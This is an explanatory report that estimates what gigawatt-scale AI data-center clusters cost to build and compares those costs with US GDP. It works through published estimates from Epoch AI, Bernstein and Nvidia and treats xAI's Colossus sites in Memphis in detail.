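# What single gigawatt-scale AI clusters cost as a share of national GDP

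## What a gigawatt-scale AI cluster is and how its cost is compared with GDP

A gigawatt-scale AI cluster consists of AI chips on one site and the buildings and equipment that serve them. It needs about one gigawatt (a billion watts) of electrical capacity. Companies such as Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) build these clusters to train AI models, experiment on them and run them for customers. The largest clusters cost tens of billions of dollars each.

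Comparing sums of that size with gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year, makes them easier to judge. The comparison is also useful for forecasts that predict AI progress from the growth of computing power. Some of these assume that spending on one training run (the long computation that produces a model) will level off at about 1% of the largest economy's GDP. How close a cluster comes to that ceiling depends on which cost is compared with GDP, and the choice can change the result by a factor of ten or more.

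### What stands on the site

Chips are the site's biggest expense. Most of them are GPUs, processors that do a great many simple calculations at once. Operators pack them into racks, metal cabinets a little over two metres tall, because chips working on the same problem must exchange data quickly and short cables help. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs and uses over 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A rack in an ordinary data center uses about 10 kilowatts. One gigawatt could power somewhat fewer than 10,000 of the Nvidia racks, or at most about 700,000 GPUs.

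Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat in a small space, and fans alone cannot remove it. Pumps push a liquid through metal plates on the chips, and the liquid passes its heat to water that carries it out of the hall. Outdoors, the site needs either cooling towers, which evaporate some of the water, or air-cooled chillers, which work like large refrigerators and can reuse much more of it. This equipment sits around the buildings or on their roofs, and it is large enough that analysts can count the units, and even the fans on each unit, in satellite photographs.

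Power arrives from the grid through a substation. Many sites also burn natural gas in their own turbines, sometimes because the turbines can start before the grid connection is ready. Diesel generators usually provide backup power during outages. The sites can also be large. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, covers 875 acres (about 3.5 square kilometres).

Here, a "cluster" means the AI chips on one site under one owner or operator, with the buildings and equipment that serve them. This boundary follows Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the largest AI data centers. Epoch counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart), share a hardware owner or facility operator, and run specialized AI hardware. The buildings need not share a network, so a single entry in Epoch's list may not work as a single machine.

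### Two ways to count a gigawatt

A gigawatt is roughly the average electricity use of a million American homes, at about one kilowatt each, or of Seattle, which uses about 9 million megawatt-hours a year. A site with one gigawatt of total capacity would use less than that, because capacity is the most it can draw. Epoch AI estimates that a site's average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, which would be 600 to 800 megawatts (MW) over the year. San Diego, which averages about 800 MW, is a closer match than Seattle.

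The phrase "a 1 GW site" has a further ambiguity, and it matters more for cost. IT power is the capacity that serves the computing hardware. Facility power is the capacity of the whole site, including cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates them by a simple formula:

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the industry's standard measure of overhead. Epoch AI uses the peak value, which it expects to be slightly above the yearly average because cooling uses the most power on hot summer days. Unless it has evidence about a particular site, it assumes a PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (companies such as Google and Amazon that run data centers on a very large scale) and 1.4 for everyone else. The 99 sites in its list have a combined IT power of 15.7 GW and facility power of 20.4 GW, an average ratio of 1.3.

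When a developer announces a 1 GW site, the gigawatt could be facility power or IT power. If the site's ratio of facility power to IT power is 1.4, 1 GW of facility power leaves 1,000 / 1.4 = 714 MW for computing hardware. If the gigawatt is IT power, the hardware gets the full 1,000 MW and the whole site needs 1,400 MW. The larger site holds 40% more computing equipment and costs about $38 billion rather than $27 billion, at Epoch AI's general estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. There is a similar gap at Abilene, where the developer, Crusoe, planned a 1.2 GW campus and Epoch AI lists 824 MW of IT power. At a ratio of 1.4, 824 MW of IT power corresponds to 1,154 MW of facility power, which is close to Crusoe's number.

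Power does not settle how much computing a site can do, since newer chips do more with each watt. For that there is the H100-equivalent: the number of Nvidia H100 chips, a model from 2022, that would match the site's peak performance on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI chose that format because, to the best of its knowledge, most frontier training runs use it. The calculation is

H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip / (1.979 × 10^15)

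where the divisor is the H100's own peak rate. (Nvidia's data sheet prints double that rate, for a mode in which the chip skips part of the arithmetic. Epoch AI halves the number, since training runs mostly do without the mode.) A chip with twice the H100's rate counts as two. For most sites nobody outside the company knows how many chips there are, so Epoch AI infers the likely type from what the owner was buying at the time and divides the IT power by the power each chip needs. A mistake about the power of a site therefore carries over into its H100-equivalents, on top of any mistake about the chips.

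### The largest sites in operation

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI ranked the largest operating sites by IT power as follows. The second column lists the hardware owner.

| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon (for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle (for OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019,000 |
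| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Only Colossus 2 and New Carlisle exceed a gigawatt of IT power. Abilene also exceeds a gigawatt if one counts facility power. Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta stay below a gigawatt even if facility power is 1.4 times IT power, so "gigawatt-scale" is a loose label for them. Together the five sites have 4.4 GW of IT power, 28% of the total for all 99 sites.

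Abilene has about a quarter more computing capacity than New Carlisle on four-fifths of the power, likely because Amazon fills its sites, including New Carlisle, with its own Trainium chips. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle gets about 790 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, compared with about 1,240 at Abilene. The last column is the best guide to what a site can train. IT power is a better guide to cost, because the price of AI hardware per watt has stayed almost flat across chip generations.

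These figures are Epoch AI's estimates, not disclosed specifications. Epoch AI derives IT power from the number of chips where it knows it, and otherwise mostly from the cooling equipment, with support from permits and company statements. About 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That range is about 890 to 1,740 MW for Colossus 2 and about 740 to 1,450 MW for New Carlisle, so either could be the larger. The 6 November edition ranked New Carlisle above Colossus 2, which it put at 946 MW. Epoch AI also estimates that its database covers only 45% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%, though it is most likely to miss smaller sites.

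### The GDP figure and the one-percent mark

*Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, a page on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, defines US GDP as the market value of the goods and services produced by labor and property in the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes the figures in two versions. Real GDP is adjusted for inflation and is used to measure growth. Current-dollar GDP values output at the prices of the day. It is the right version to divide cluster costs by, because companies pay for their clusters at those prices too.

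The latest US GDP figure is for the third quarter of 2026. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), released on 29 October, put current-dollar GDP growth at an annual rate of 5.6%, which corresponds to a level of about $33.01 trillion. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), released on 25 November, raised the growth rate to 6.2% and the corresponding level to about **$33.06 trillion**. This level is calculated from the growth rates; BEA did not print it in the release. Every US share below uses $33.06 trillion as its denominator, so the one-percent mark is about **$331 billion**.

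The GDP level is an annual rate, meaning what the economy would produce in a year at that quarter's pace. Actual output in the three months was about one-fourth of that, or some $8.3 trillion. The number may still change a little, because BEA will publish a third estimate on 23 December 2026, according to Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). The November revision moved the one-percent mark by less than half a billion dollars, and another of that size would not affect a comparison with clusters whose costs are uncertain by billions.

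### Three shares from one cluster

A hypothetical cluster has a capital cost of $40 billion. Capital cost here means the cost of everything needed to put the cluster into operation: chips, servers, network, buildings, electrical and cooling equipment, and land. The owner builds the cluster over two years, then uses all of it for one four-month training run. The hardware lasts five years.

The *cost share* is the whole capital cost divided by one year's GDP:

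$40 billion / $33,060 billion = 0.121%

The *annual build share* takes only the average spending per year of construction, which is $20 billion:

$20 billion / $33,060 billion = 0.060%

The *run share* is the cost of one training run divided by GDP. The run occupies the cluster for 4 of the 60 months that its hardware lasts, so it uses up one-fifteenth of the $40 billion, or $2.67 billion:

$2.67 billion / $33,060 billion = 0.0081%

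The cost share is fifteen times the run share because the hardware is assumed to last 60 months and the run takes 4. This ratio is the same for a cluster of any price, but a hardware life of three years would reduce it to nine. The estimate of the run's cost is deliberately rough. It leaves out electricity and staff, which makes it too low, and it writes off the buildings as fast as the chips, which makes it too high because buildings last much longer.

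To make the gap easier to see, the table gives the price at which a cluster with the same timetable would reach 1% of GDP on each measure.

| Measure | Share for the $40 billion cluster | Price at which the share reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost share | 0.121% | $331 billion |
| Annual build share | 0.060% | $661 billion |
| Run share | 0.0081% | about $5 trillion |

A company could thus own a cluster that cost $331 billion, or 1% of US GDP, train a model on all of it for four months, and spend about $22 billion on the run, or 0.07% of GDP. The 1% ceiling in the forecasts applies to a training run, so comparing it with the price of a whole cluster overstates the run's cost about fifteenfold under these assumptions. The cluster's price still matters to the forecasts because someone has to finance all of it before the first run can start.

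### Why a cost share is not a slice of output

A cluster's capital cost is a stock, a single sum for something that takes years to build and lasts for years, while GDP is a flow, measured in dollars per year. Dividing a stock by a flow gives a length of time, so a cost share of 0.121% equals about ten and a half hours of American output, and a share of 1% equals 3.65 days. The ratio is a fair way to convey size, and people often use it for public debt, but it does not mean that the country devoted that share of one year's output to the cluster.

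The annual build share is a closer comparison because it sets spending per year against output per year. However, payment and construction can still happen in different years. Epoch AI notes that its cost estimates reflect the capital a data center requires by the time it becomes operational, and that an owner who borrows may repay the loans many years later.

Imports widen the gap further. GDP counts what the United States produces, and a large part of a cluster comes from abroad. When a company buys a foreign-made server, BEA adds the purchase to investment and subtracts it again as an import, so the server itself adds nothing to GDP. James Hamilton described the same effect across the whole economy in *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser. AI investment again made a big contribution to growth, but the net contribution was more modest because much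 of the money went to imported goods. The price of land is also excluded from GDP, because the land already existed. Of the $40 billion in the example, the part that counts toward US GDP would be mostly construction work, equipment from domestic factories, and whatever domestic firms earn from designing and selling the chips.

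## What one gigawatt of AI computing costs to build

Published estimates of the cost of building one gigawatt of AI computing range from about $30 billion to about $80 billion. They differ partly because analysts disagree about prices. In addition, some estimates are for a gigawatt of IT power and others for a gigawatt of facility power, and they are based on different chips and include different costs. Epoch AI's model is the best place to start because Epoch AI publishes its method and applies it to every site in its database.

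### How Epoch AI gets from cooling units to dollars

Epoch AI first estimates a site's IT power and then multiplies it by a fixed price. For most sites the evidence is the cooling equipment in satellite images. Analysts have fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It converts a unit's type, and features such as the number and diameter of its fans, into the heat that the unit can remove. Then:

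IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The division is necessary because the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting, which are not part of IT power.

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW. The match was looser in checks against other kinds of reference values, such as estimates from the number of chips, where the model's results were between 77% and 118% of the reference. The method also depends on identifying the equipment correctly. Analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

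If Epoch AI knows how many chips a site has, it can use a more reliable formula:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 accounts for equipment outside the servers, such as the switches that connect them. Epoch AI took it from a reference design for Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell-generation chip system. For the newer GB300, Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* gives a power draw of 132–140 kW for a rack of 72 chips, or about 1.9 kW per chip. A site with 100,000 of those chips would need about 217 MW of IT power (100,000 × 1.9 kW × 1.14).

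The last step is to apply the price of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which includes $26 billion for servers and network equipment and $12 billion for the facility, land and utility works such as substations. The site with 100,000 chips would cost about $8.2 billion, with $5.6 billion for hardware and $2.6 billion for the rest. Per gigawatt of facility power, the price is $32 billion at an overhead ratio of 1.2 and $27 billion at 1.4. Epoch AI gives $30 billion as typical.

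Epoch AI uses the same price per gigawatt for every site, regardless of its chips or opening date. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists Abilene at $31.2 billion for 824 MW and New Carlisle at $39.3 billion for 1,037 MW. Both work out to $37.9 billion per gigawatt, although the two sites use very different chips. Each cost in the database is therefore a power estimate converted into dollars and includes no separate information about what the owner paid.

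An error in the power estimate changes the cost estimate by the same proportion. Epoch AI's usual margin of error is a factor of 1.4 either way, so a site that it puts at 1 GW could cost from $27 billion to $53 billion. The cost per gigawatt is also uncertain because it varies with the hardware, the buyer's negotiated discount, local wages and tax breaks.

### Why $44 billion became $38 billion

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), published when the database launched in November 2025, put the typical cost higher, at $44 billion per gigawatt, with $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else. The newer figure, published within a year, is 14% lower, but the two use different units. The older one is per gigawatt of *server power*, which leaves out the switches between servers and other shared equipment, while the newer one is per gigawatt of IT power,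 which includes them. One gigawatt of server power corresponds to 1.14 GW of IT power, so dividing the old figures by 1.14 makes them comparable with the new ones.

| | Per GW of server power, November 2025 | Divided by 1.14 | Current price per GW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $30 billion | $26.3 billion | $26 billion |
| Everything else | $14 billion | $12.3 billion | $12 billion |
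| Total | $44 billion | $38.6 billion | $38 billion |

The change of unit explains nearly the whole difference. Epoch AI does not explain the new number in its methodology, so this is an inference from the arithmetic, but the price per gigawatt of facility power supports it. Epoch AI (2025) put that price at $29 billion in November 2025, and it is about $30 billion now. If AI data centers had become 14% cheaper, that price should have fallen too.

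### What other analysts and companies estimate

The brokerage Bernstein published three estimates within a year. In October 2025 it estimated about $35 billion per gigawatt for GB200 racks, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). In June 2026 it estimated $47 billion for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, according to 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. It lowered that estimate in October 2026, after cutting its price estimate for a Vera Rubin rack from $9.1 million to $7.52 million. 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026) gives the new range as $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion, depending on the chip. Vera Rubin is at the top of the range, and Jalapeno, a chip OpenAI designed for itself, is among the cheaper options.

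The $47 billion figure is therefore out of date. It also probably comes from a single estimate, Bernstein's. Young Liu, the chairman of the server maker Foxconn, gave the same number in June, but he was probably repeating Bernstein's calculation, because his figures for the number of racks, the price of each and the annual electricity bill all match Bernstein's (Mujtaba, *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*).

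Nvidia's figures are higher. The company gave $50–60 billion per gigawatt on an earnings call in 2025, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said $50 billion in October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. Huang was introducing a product that shortens installation, and he argued that a gigawatt site could earn $40 billion a year, so a three-month delay would postpone $10 billion of revenue. His $50 billion is a round number from a sales presentation, but the list of what it covers is unusually complete.

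*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a Brookings Institution paper, estimates that a 1 GW campus costs about $41 billion to build. IT equipment makes up around two-thirds of that, close to Epoch AI's 68%.

At the low end, Bloomberg estimated that a hypothetical 1 GW site near Abilene, Texas, would cost about $30 billion. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, reports that Bloomberg combined its own equipment estimates with development costs from Cushman & Wakefield, a real-estate firm, and used the upper end of both. Cushman & Wakefield separately estimates that new data centers in the United States and Canada cost an average of $17.6 million per megawatt to develop, excluding chips.

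The highest figure, about $80 billion, has the weakest source. It comes from a comment by kenjackson on the forum Hacker News, quoting an article in which IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, says it takes that much "to fill up" a one-gigawatt data center.

In the table, the column for the kind of gigawatt repeats the original wording where it does not distinguish between IT and facility power.

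| Author | Date | Chips | Kind of gigawatt | What the estimate covers | Cost per GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | November 2026 | Any | IT power | Hardware, facility, land, utility works | $38 billion |
| Epoch AI | November 2026 | Any | Facility power | Same | About $30 billion |
| Bernstein | October 2025 | GB200 | Facility power (inferred) | Racks and physical infrastructure | $35 billion |
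| Bernstein; Foxconn's chairman | June 2026 | Vera Rubin | Facility power | Racks, electrical and cooling equipment, land, buildings | $47 billion |
| Bernstein | October 2026 | Several types | Probably facility power | Capital spending | $34.6–39.5 billion |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | September 2026 | AI training hardware | "1 GW AI campus" | IT equipment, real estate, power infrastructure | $41 billion |
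| Nvidia | 2025 | Probably future ones | "GW" | Data center | $50–60 billion |
| Nvidia | October 2026 | Nvidia's | "Gigawatt data center" | Land, power, building, computing, network, storage, cooling | $50 billion |
| Bloomberg | October 2026 | Servers at $17.1 billion | "1 GW data center" | Building and equipment, with contingency | $30 billion |
| IBM's chief executive | Undated | Unspecified | "One-gigawatt data center" | Filling the data center | About $80 billion |
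| Cushman & Wakefield | September 2026 | None | Per megawatt | Development only | $17.6 billion |

### Which gigawatt Bernstein means

Bernstein's June estimate contains enough detail to work out which kind of gigawatt it uses. A Vera Rubin rack has a power rating of 220 kW, and the analysts assumed that racks use about 78% of a site's electricity. The number of racks in a gigawatt is then

1,000,000 kW × 0.78 / 220 kW ≈ 3,545

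which is within rounding of the 3,557 racks in the estimate. Those racks cost $32.3 billion, and another $15 billion for physical infrastructure brings the total to $47.3 billion. Dividing the gigawatt by 3,557 racks gives 281 kW each, or 61 kW more than a rack's rating. The difference is the rack's share of cooling and other loads, so Bernstein's gigawatt must be facility power.

Bernstein's October 2025 estimate leads to the same conclusion. It put the cost of a GB200 rack at $5.9 million, including $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for the rack's share of the infrastructure. At that price, $35 billion buys about 5,900 racks, or one for every 169 kW of site capacity, well above the 132–140 kW that even the newer GB300 rack draws.

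Comparing Bernstein's estimates with Epoch AI's $38 billion requires converting them to cost per gigawatt of IT power. IT power is 78% of the site's capacity if the racks hold all the IT equipment, or 89% if switches and other equipment outside the racks add Epoch AI's 14%. The October 2025 estimate of $35 billion then becomes $39–45 billion, slightly above Epoch AI's price. The current estimate of $39.5 billion for Vera Rubin becomes $44–51 billion, and the June estimate becomes $53–61 billion.

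Bloomberg's scenario probably uses facility power too. It includes $17.1 billion for chips and servers. Epoch AI's $26 billion for hardware works out to $18.6 billion per gigawatt of facility power, assuming an overhead ratio of 1.4. The two $30 billion estimates therefore agree fairly well.

### Construction, power plants and contingency

Bernstein used an infrastructure cost of about $15 billion per gigawatt in both October 2025 and June 2026. Epoch AI's figure is lower, at $12 billion, even though it is for a gigawatt of IT power, which needs a larger site. Other evidence also suggests that $12 billion is somewhat low. *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), a Goldman Sachs Global Institute analysis, puts next-generation AI data centers at $15–20 million per megawatt, compared with roughly $10 million for older cloud facilities. Cushman & Wakefield's average of $17.6 million is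 in the middle of that range. According to Exame, that average has risen 21% since the late-2024 edition because of supply shortages, specialist wages and more expensive components. If the average refers to IT power, using it instead of Epoch AI's $12 billion would raise the total from $38 billion to $43.6 billion per gigawatt.

A dedicated power plant would add only 8% to Epoch AI's total, which does not include one. Lee and Greenbaum assume $2,500 per kilowatt for new generating capacity and an overhead ratio of 1.2, so a site with 1 GW of IT power would need 1.2 GW of capacity, at a cost of $3 billion. Epoch AI's related model of annual costs assumes that all electricity comes from the grid. Some developers build much larger plants to serve several sites or sell power to the grid, and those plants should be listed separately.

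Contingency, the reserve for surprises and price increases, makes up a similar share of the cost. Bloomberg's scenario includes $2.79 billion for it, 9% of the total. Epoch AI lists no contingency, which makes sense for a site that already exists, because any reserve the owner spent is already counted in the cost of the building or the equipment. An announced budget for a future site may include a reserve that the developer never spends.

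Neither item comes close to explaining the gap between $30 billion and $50 billion. What the gigawatt measures and the price of the chips matter more.

### Whether hardware costs the same per watt

Epoch AI's single price per gigawatt is accurate only if hardware costs about the same per watt in every chip generation. A Vera Rubin rack costs about twice as much as a GB300 rack, but it also uses about 60% more power, so a gigawatt holds fewer of them, which offsets part of the higher price.

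Morgan Stanley estimates the GB300's price at about $4 million per rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%*. The following table divides each rack's price by its power. Lee and Greenbaum give $80,500 and 3,000 watts per chip, so the table multiplies both by 72 to get figures for a whole rack.

| Rack | Price estimate from | Price | Power | Cost per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
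| GB300 | Morgan Stanley | About $4 million | 132–140 kW | $29–30 |
| Vera Rubin | Lee and Greenbaum | $5.8 million | 216 kW | $27 |
| Vera Rubin | Bernstein, October 2026 | $7.52 million | 220 kW | $34 |
| Vera Rubin | Morgan Stanley | $7.8 million | 220 kW | $35 |
| Vera Rubin | Bernstein, June 2026 | $9.1 million | 220 kW | $41 |

Epoch AI's hardware price of $26 per watt of IT power, equivalent to $29.60 per watt of server power, fits the GB300 well. For Vera Rubin, the cost per watt would fall slightly at Lee and Greenbaum's price but rise by 13–20% at Bernstein's current price. At Bernstein's June price, it would have risen by around 40%. The comparison is approximate, since analysts do not all include the same network equipment in the price of a rack.

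Memory accounts for much of the disagreement. A June report put the price of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that sits next to the processor, at about $16.60 per gigabyte. Bernstein's analysts expected about $53 by 2027, when Nvidia would be shipping Vera Rubin in volume. At that price, the high-bandwidth memory in one rack costs $1.09 million, compared with about $340,000 at the June price. Ordinary memory and storage bring the rack's memory and storage total to $3.2 million, compared with $3.96 million for its 72 processors. The analysts also expected Nvidia to pass the increase on to buyers. In April, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Amy Hood of Microsoft both named memory prices as a main reason for their growing AI spending, according to Exame's *Novo sistema de IA da Nvidia terá custo recorde por rack* (2026).

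Lower expectations for memory prices were among the main reasons Bernstein cut its estimate in October, but cheaper racks explain only part of the cut. With 3,557 racks at $7.52 million each and the same $15 billion for infrastructure, a gigawatt would cost $41.7 billion. The published maximum is $39.5 billion, which implies that the analysts also assumed fewer racks or cheaper infrastructure.

The flat price Epoch AI assumes therefore works for sites full of Blackwell chips but is somewhat too low for Vera Rubin. At Bernstein's current price, hardware would cost about $30 billion per gigawatt of IT power instead of $26 billion, and the whole site $42 billion instead of $38 billion. With Cushman & Wakefield's construction cost as well, the total would be about $48 billion, near the middle of Bernstein's converted range of $44–51 billion and close to Huang's $50 billion. For a new Vera Rubin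 site, a total in the high $40 billions is more realistic than $38 billion.

A company's choice of chip supplier changes the total cost less than chip prices suggest. 东方财富网's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026) notes that large price differences between chips and servers become much smaller when Bernstein compares sites with the same power. The cheapest option in the October range costs 12% less than Vera Rubin.

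Bernstein estimates that a Vera Rubin rack delivers 3.5 times the 8-bit performance of a Blackwell rack, at about 1.9 times the price of a GB300. The cost of a given amount of computation therefore falls by nearly half, even though the cost of a gigawatt rises.

### Replacing the chips

All of these prices, with the possible exception of the $80 billion, are for one set of chips. Lee and Greenbaum give a typical life of four to six years for AI chips, roughly 20 years for buildings and 25 years or more for power equipment, so a site needs several sets during its life. With Epoch AI's prices, and assuming that new hardware costs as much per watt as the old, 12 years of operation would require:

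- $12 billion + 3 × $26 billion = $90 billion if chips last four years
- $12 billion + 2 × $26 billion = $64 billion if chips last six years

Nobody knows yet which is closer. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every year, and each one makes the old chips less attractive to run. But Lee and Greenbaum observe that rents for Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips are still high enough to suggest a useful life of five to six years or more. They add that the high rents may only reflect the current shortage of computing capacity.

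The effect also shows in annual costs. Epoch AI models a site with 1 GW of IT power and converts most of its capital cost into equal yearly payments that recover the investment with a return:

yearly payment = capital cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where r is the required rate of return and n is the life in years. With Epoch AI's assumptions, the fraction after the multiplication sign is 0.24 for servers and network equipment and 0.13 for the facility. Applied to $26 billion and $12 billion, that makes about $7.8 billion a year. Electricity adds about $0.6 billion, and taxes, maintenance and smaller items bring Epoch AI's total to $8.5 billion. If IT equipment lasted only three years the total would be about $13 billion, and if it lasted seven it would be $7 billion.

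A simpler calculation from Bernstein's figures also puts depreciation well above electricity costs, even though Bernstein's electricity estimate is about twice Epoch AI's. Spreading $47.3 billion evenly over six years gives $7.9 billion of depreciation a year, six times the $1.3 billion electricity bill. The electricity estimate is higher because Bernstein assumes a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour rather than 8.3 and has the site running at full power all year.

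IBM's $80 billion figure might include replacing the hardware once. If two-thirds of Nvidia's $50 billion is hardware, buying it again would bring the total to about $83 billion. But IBM's phrase "fill up" sounds like a single purchase, and the figure is hard to use without a breakdown. Replacement also happens years after the site opens, so its cost belongs with that later year's spending and GDP, not in the initial cost share.

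### One gigawatt as a share of GDP

Excluding the $80 billion figure, estimates for a complete site range from about $30 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. That is **0.09% to 0.18%** of the US GDP of $33.06 trillion, or 8 to 16 hours of American output. The low end is for a gigawatt of facility power. The high end is the top of Nvidia's 2025 range, and Bernstein's June estimate reaches it only when converted to cost per gigawatt of IT power.

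The plausible range for a gigawatt of IT power is narrower. A site with Blackwell chips costs about $38 billion at Epoch AI's price, or 0.11% of GDP. A Vera Rubin site at $48 billion would cost 0.15%. AI spending becomes large relative to the economy because companies are building so many of these sites. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the whole US buildout will require an average of 3.6% of GDP per year from 2025 to 2032.

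## xAI's Colossus clusters in Memphis

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest AI cluster in operation. At Epoch AI's latest estimate of 1,246 MW of IT power, it cost about $47 billion, or **0.14% of US GDP**. Colossus 1, an older site in the same city, cost about $13 billion, or 0.04%. xAI built both sites, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX went public in June, and its filings include chip counts, megawatts and capital spending, which readers can use to check Epoch AI's estimates.

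### Colossus 1

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of construction to April 2024, when xAI began converting a former Electrolux factory. By early September the site had 100,000 H100 chips, 139 MW of IT power and an estimated cost of $5.3 billion. It reached 278 MW and $10.5 billion in February 2025. In July 2025 xAI added 30,000 newer chips, which brought the site to 340 MW and $12.9 billion. It has stayed at that level since, apart from one temporary dip.

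The cluster cost 0.039% of annual US GDP, or about three and a half hours of American output. Construction took 15 months, so spending averaged about $10.4 billion a year, or 0.031% of annual GDP.

The cost estimate dips in September 2025 because it is based on the site's power. Epoch AI lowered its figure for the site's power to 268 MW that month, after xAI had removed some of the chillers. This cut the cost estimate from $12.9 billion to $10.2 billion, although xAI had not recovered any of the money it had spent.

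### Colossus 2, stage by stage

Work on Colossus 2 began at the end of February 2025, when crews started clearing land next to an existing building. The power and cost figures below come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, except in the November row, where the cost is the latest power estimate multiplied by the $37.9 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI uses for the other stages.

| Stage | IT power | Chips | H100-equivalents | Cost | Cost share |
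|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 239 MW | 110,000 | 278,000 | $9.1 billion | 0.028% |
| April 2026 | 490 MW | 220,000 | 556,000 | $18.6 billion | 0.056% |
| June 2026 | 946 MW | 440,000 | 1,112,000 | $35.8 billion | 0.108% |
| Late November 2026 | 1,246 MW | About 550,000 | 1,475,000 | $47.2 billion | 0.143% |
| February 2027 (projected) | 1,531 MW | – | 1,824,000 | $58.0 billion | 0.175% |

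Spread over the 21 months from the first land clearing to the end of November, $47.2 billion comes to about $27 billion a year, an annual build share of 0.08%. If the site reaches 1,531 MW on schedule, the average over two years will be about $29 billion a year, or 0.09%.

The chip counts for the first three stages come from SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of the registration document for its share sale. The filing also gives the "compute power" of each group of chips. The first 110,000 are GB200s with about 210 MW, and the next 110,000 are GB300s with 220 MW. An expansion then adds at least 220,000 more GB300s and over 400 MW. Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean the power of the servers alone, and its usual 14% for switches and other shared equipment gives

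(210 + 220 + 400) MW × 1.14 = 946 MW

The June estimate is therefore SpaceX's own number converted to different units. Satellite images provide a separate, rougher check. Epoch AI calculates that the cooling equipment visible in June could support about 850 MW of IT power and the power equipment about 900 MW. Both figures are slightly below 946 MW, but the differences are well within the method's usual error.

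A statement by Musk may also explain the latest step. On 25 September he wrote on X that Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s, according to Heffernan's article *SpaceX* on the site Live Trading News. At the filing's 2 kW per GB300, those chips need 1,090 MW of server power, or 1,243 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's late-November estimate is only 3 MW higher. Epoch AI may have reached it another way, but the close match suggests that the estimate covers roughly the site Musk described two months earlier.

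### The gigawatt of January 2026

Colossus 2 came online in January 2026. Musk said it launched with 1 GW of capacity, but satellite images showed enough cooling equipment for only about 350 MW, according to *Spam и Gun Range*, an article on the Russian technology site ServerNews.

Epoch AI's entry for 13 January is lower still, at 239 MW, because Epoch counts only the chips it believes were running. Images from that day show one array of large dry coolers almost finished and two more under construction, so some of the visible cooling was for chips xAI had not yet switched on.

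The choice of number changes the cost share about fourfold:

| Basis | Power | Cost at Epoch AI's price | Cost share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's announcement | 1,000 MW | $37.9 billion | 0.115% |
| Cooling equipment on site | 350 MW | $13.3 billion | 0.040% |
| Chips in operation | 239 MW | $9.1 billion | 0.028% |

Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together had only 579 MW of IT power, still short of a gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 passed a gigawatt in November, ten months after the announcement, while Musk's chip count would put the date in September. When a site is growing this fast, its announced capacity can be closer to what it will have at the end of the year than to its current capacity.

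SpaceX's official figures leave some of the same ambiguity. The S-1/A lists the two Colossus sites as having "approximately 1.0 gigawatt of compute power". The chips it describes as already online at Colossus 2 account for 430 MW, and Colossus 1 adds about 298 MW if Epoch AI's estimate is converted to server power, for a total of about 728 MW. The rest would have to come from the expansion, which the filing describes as not yet fully operational.

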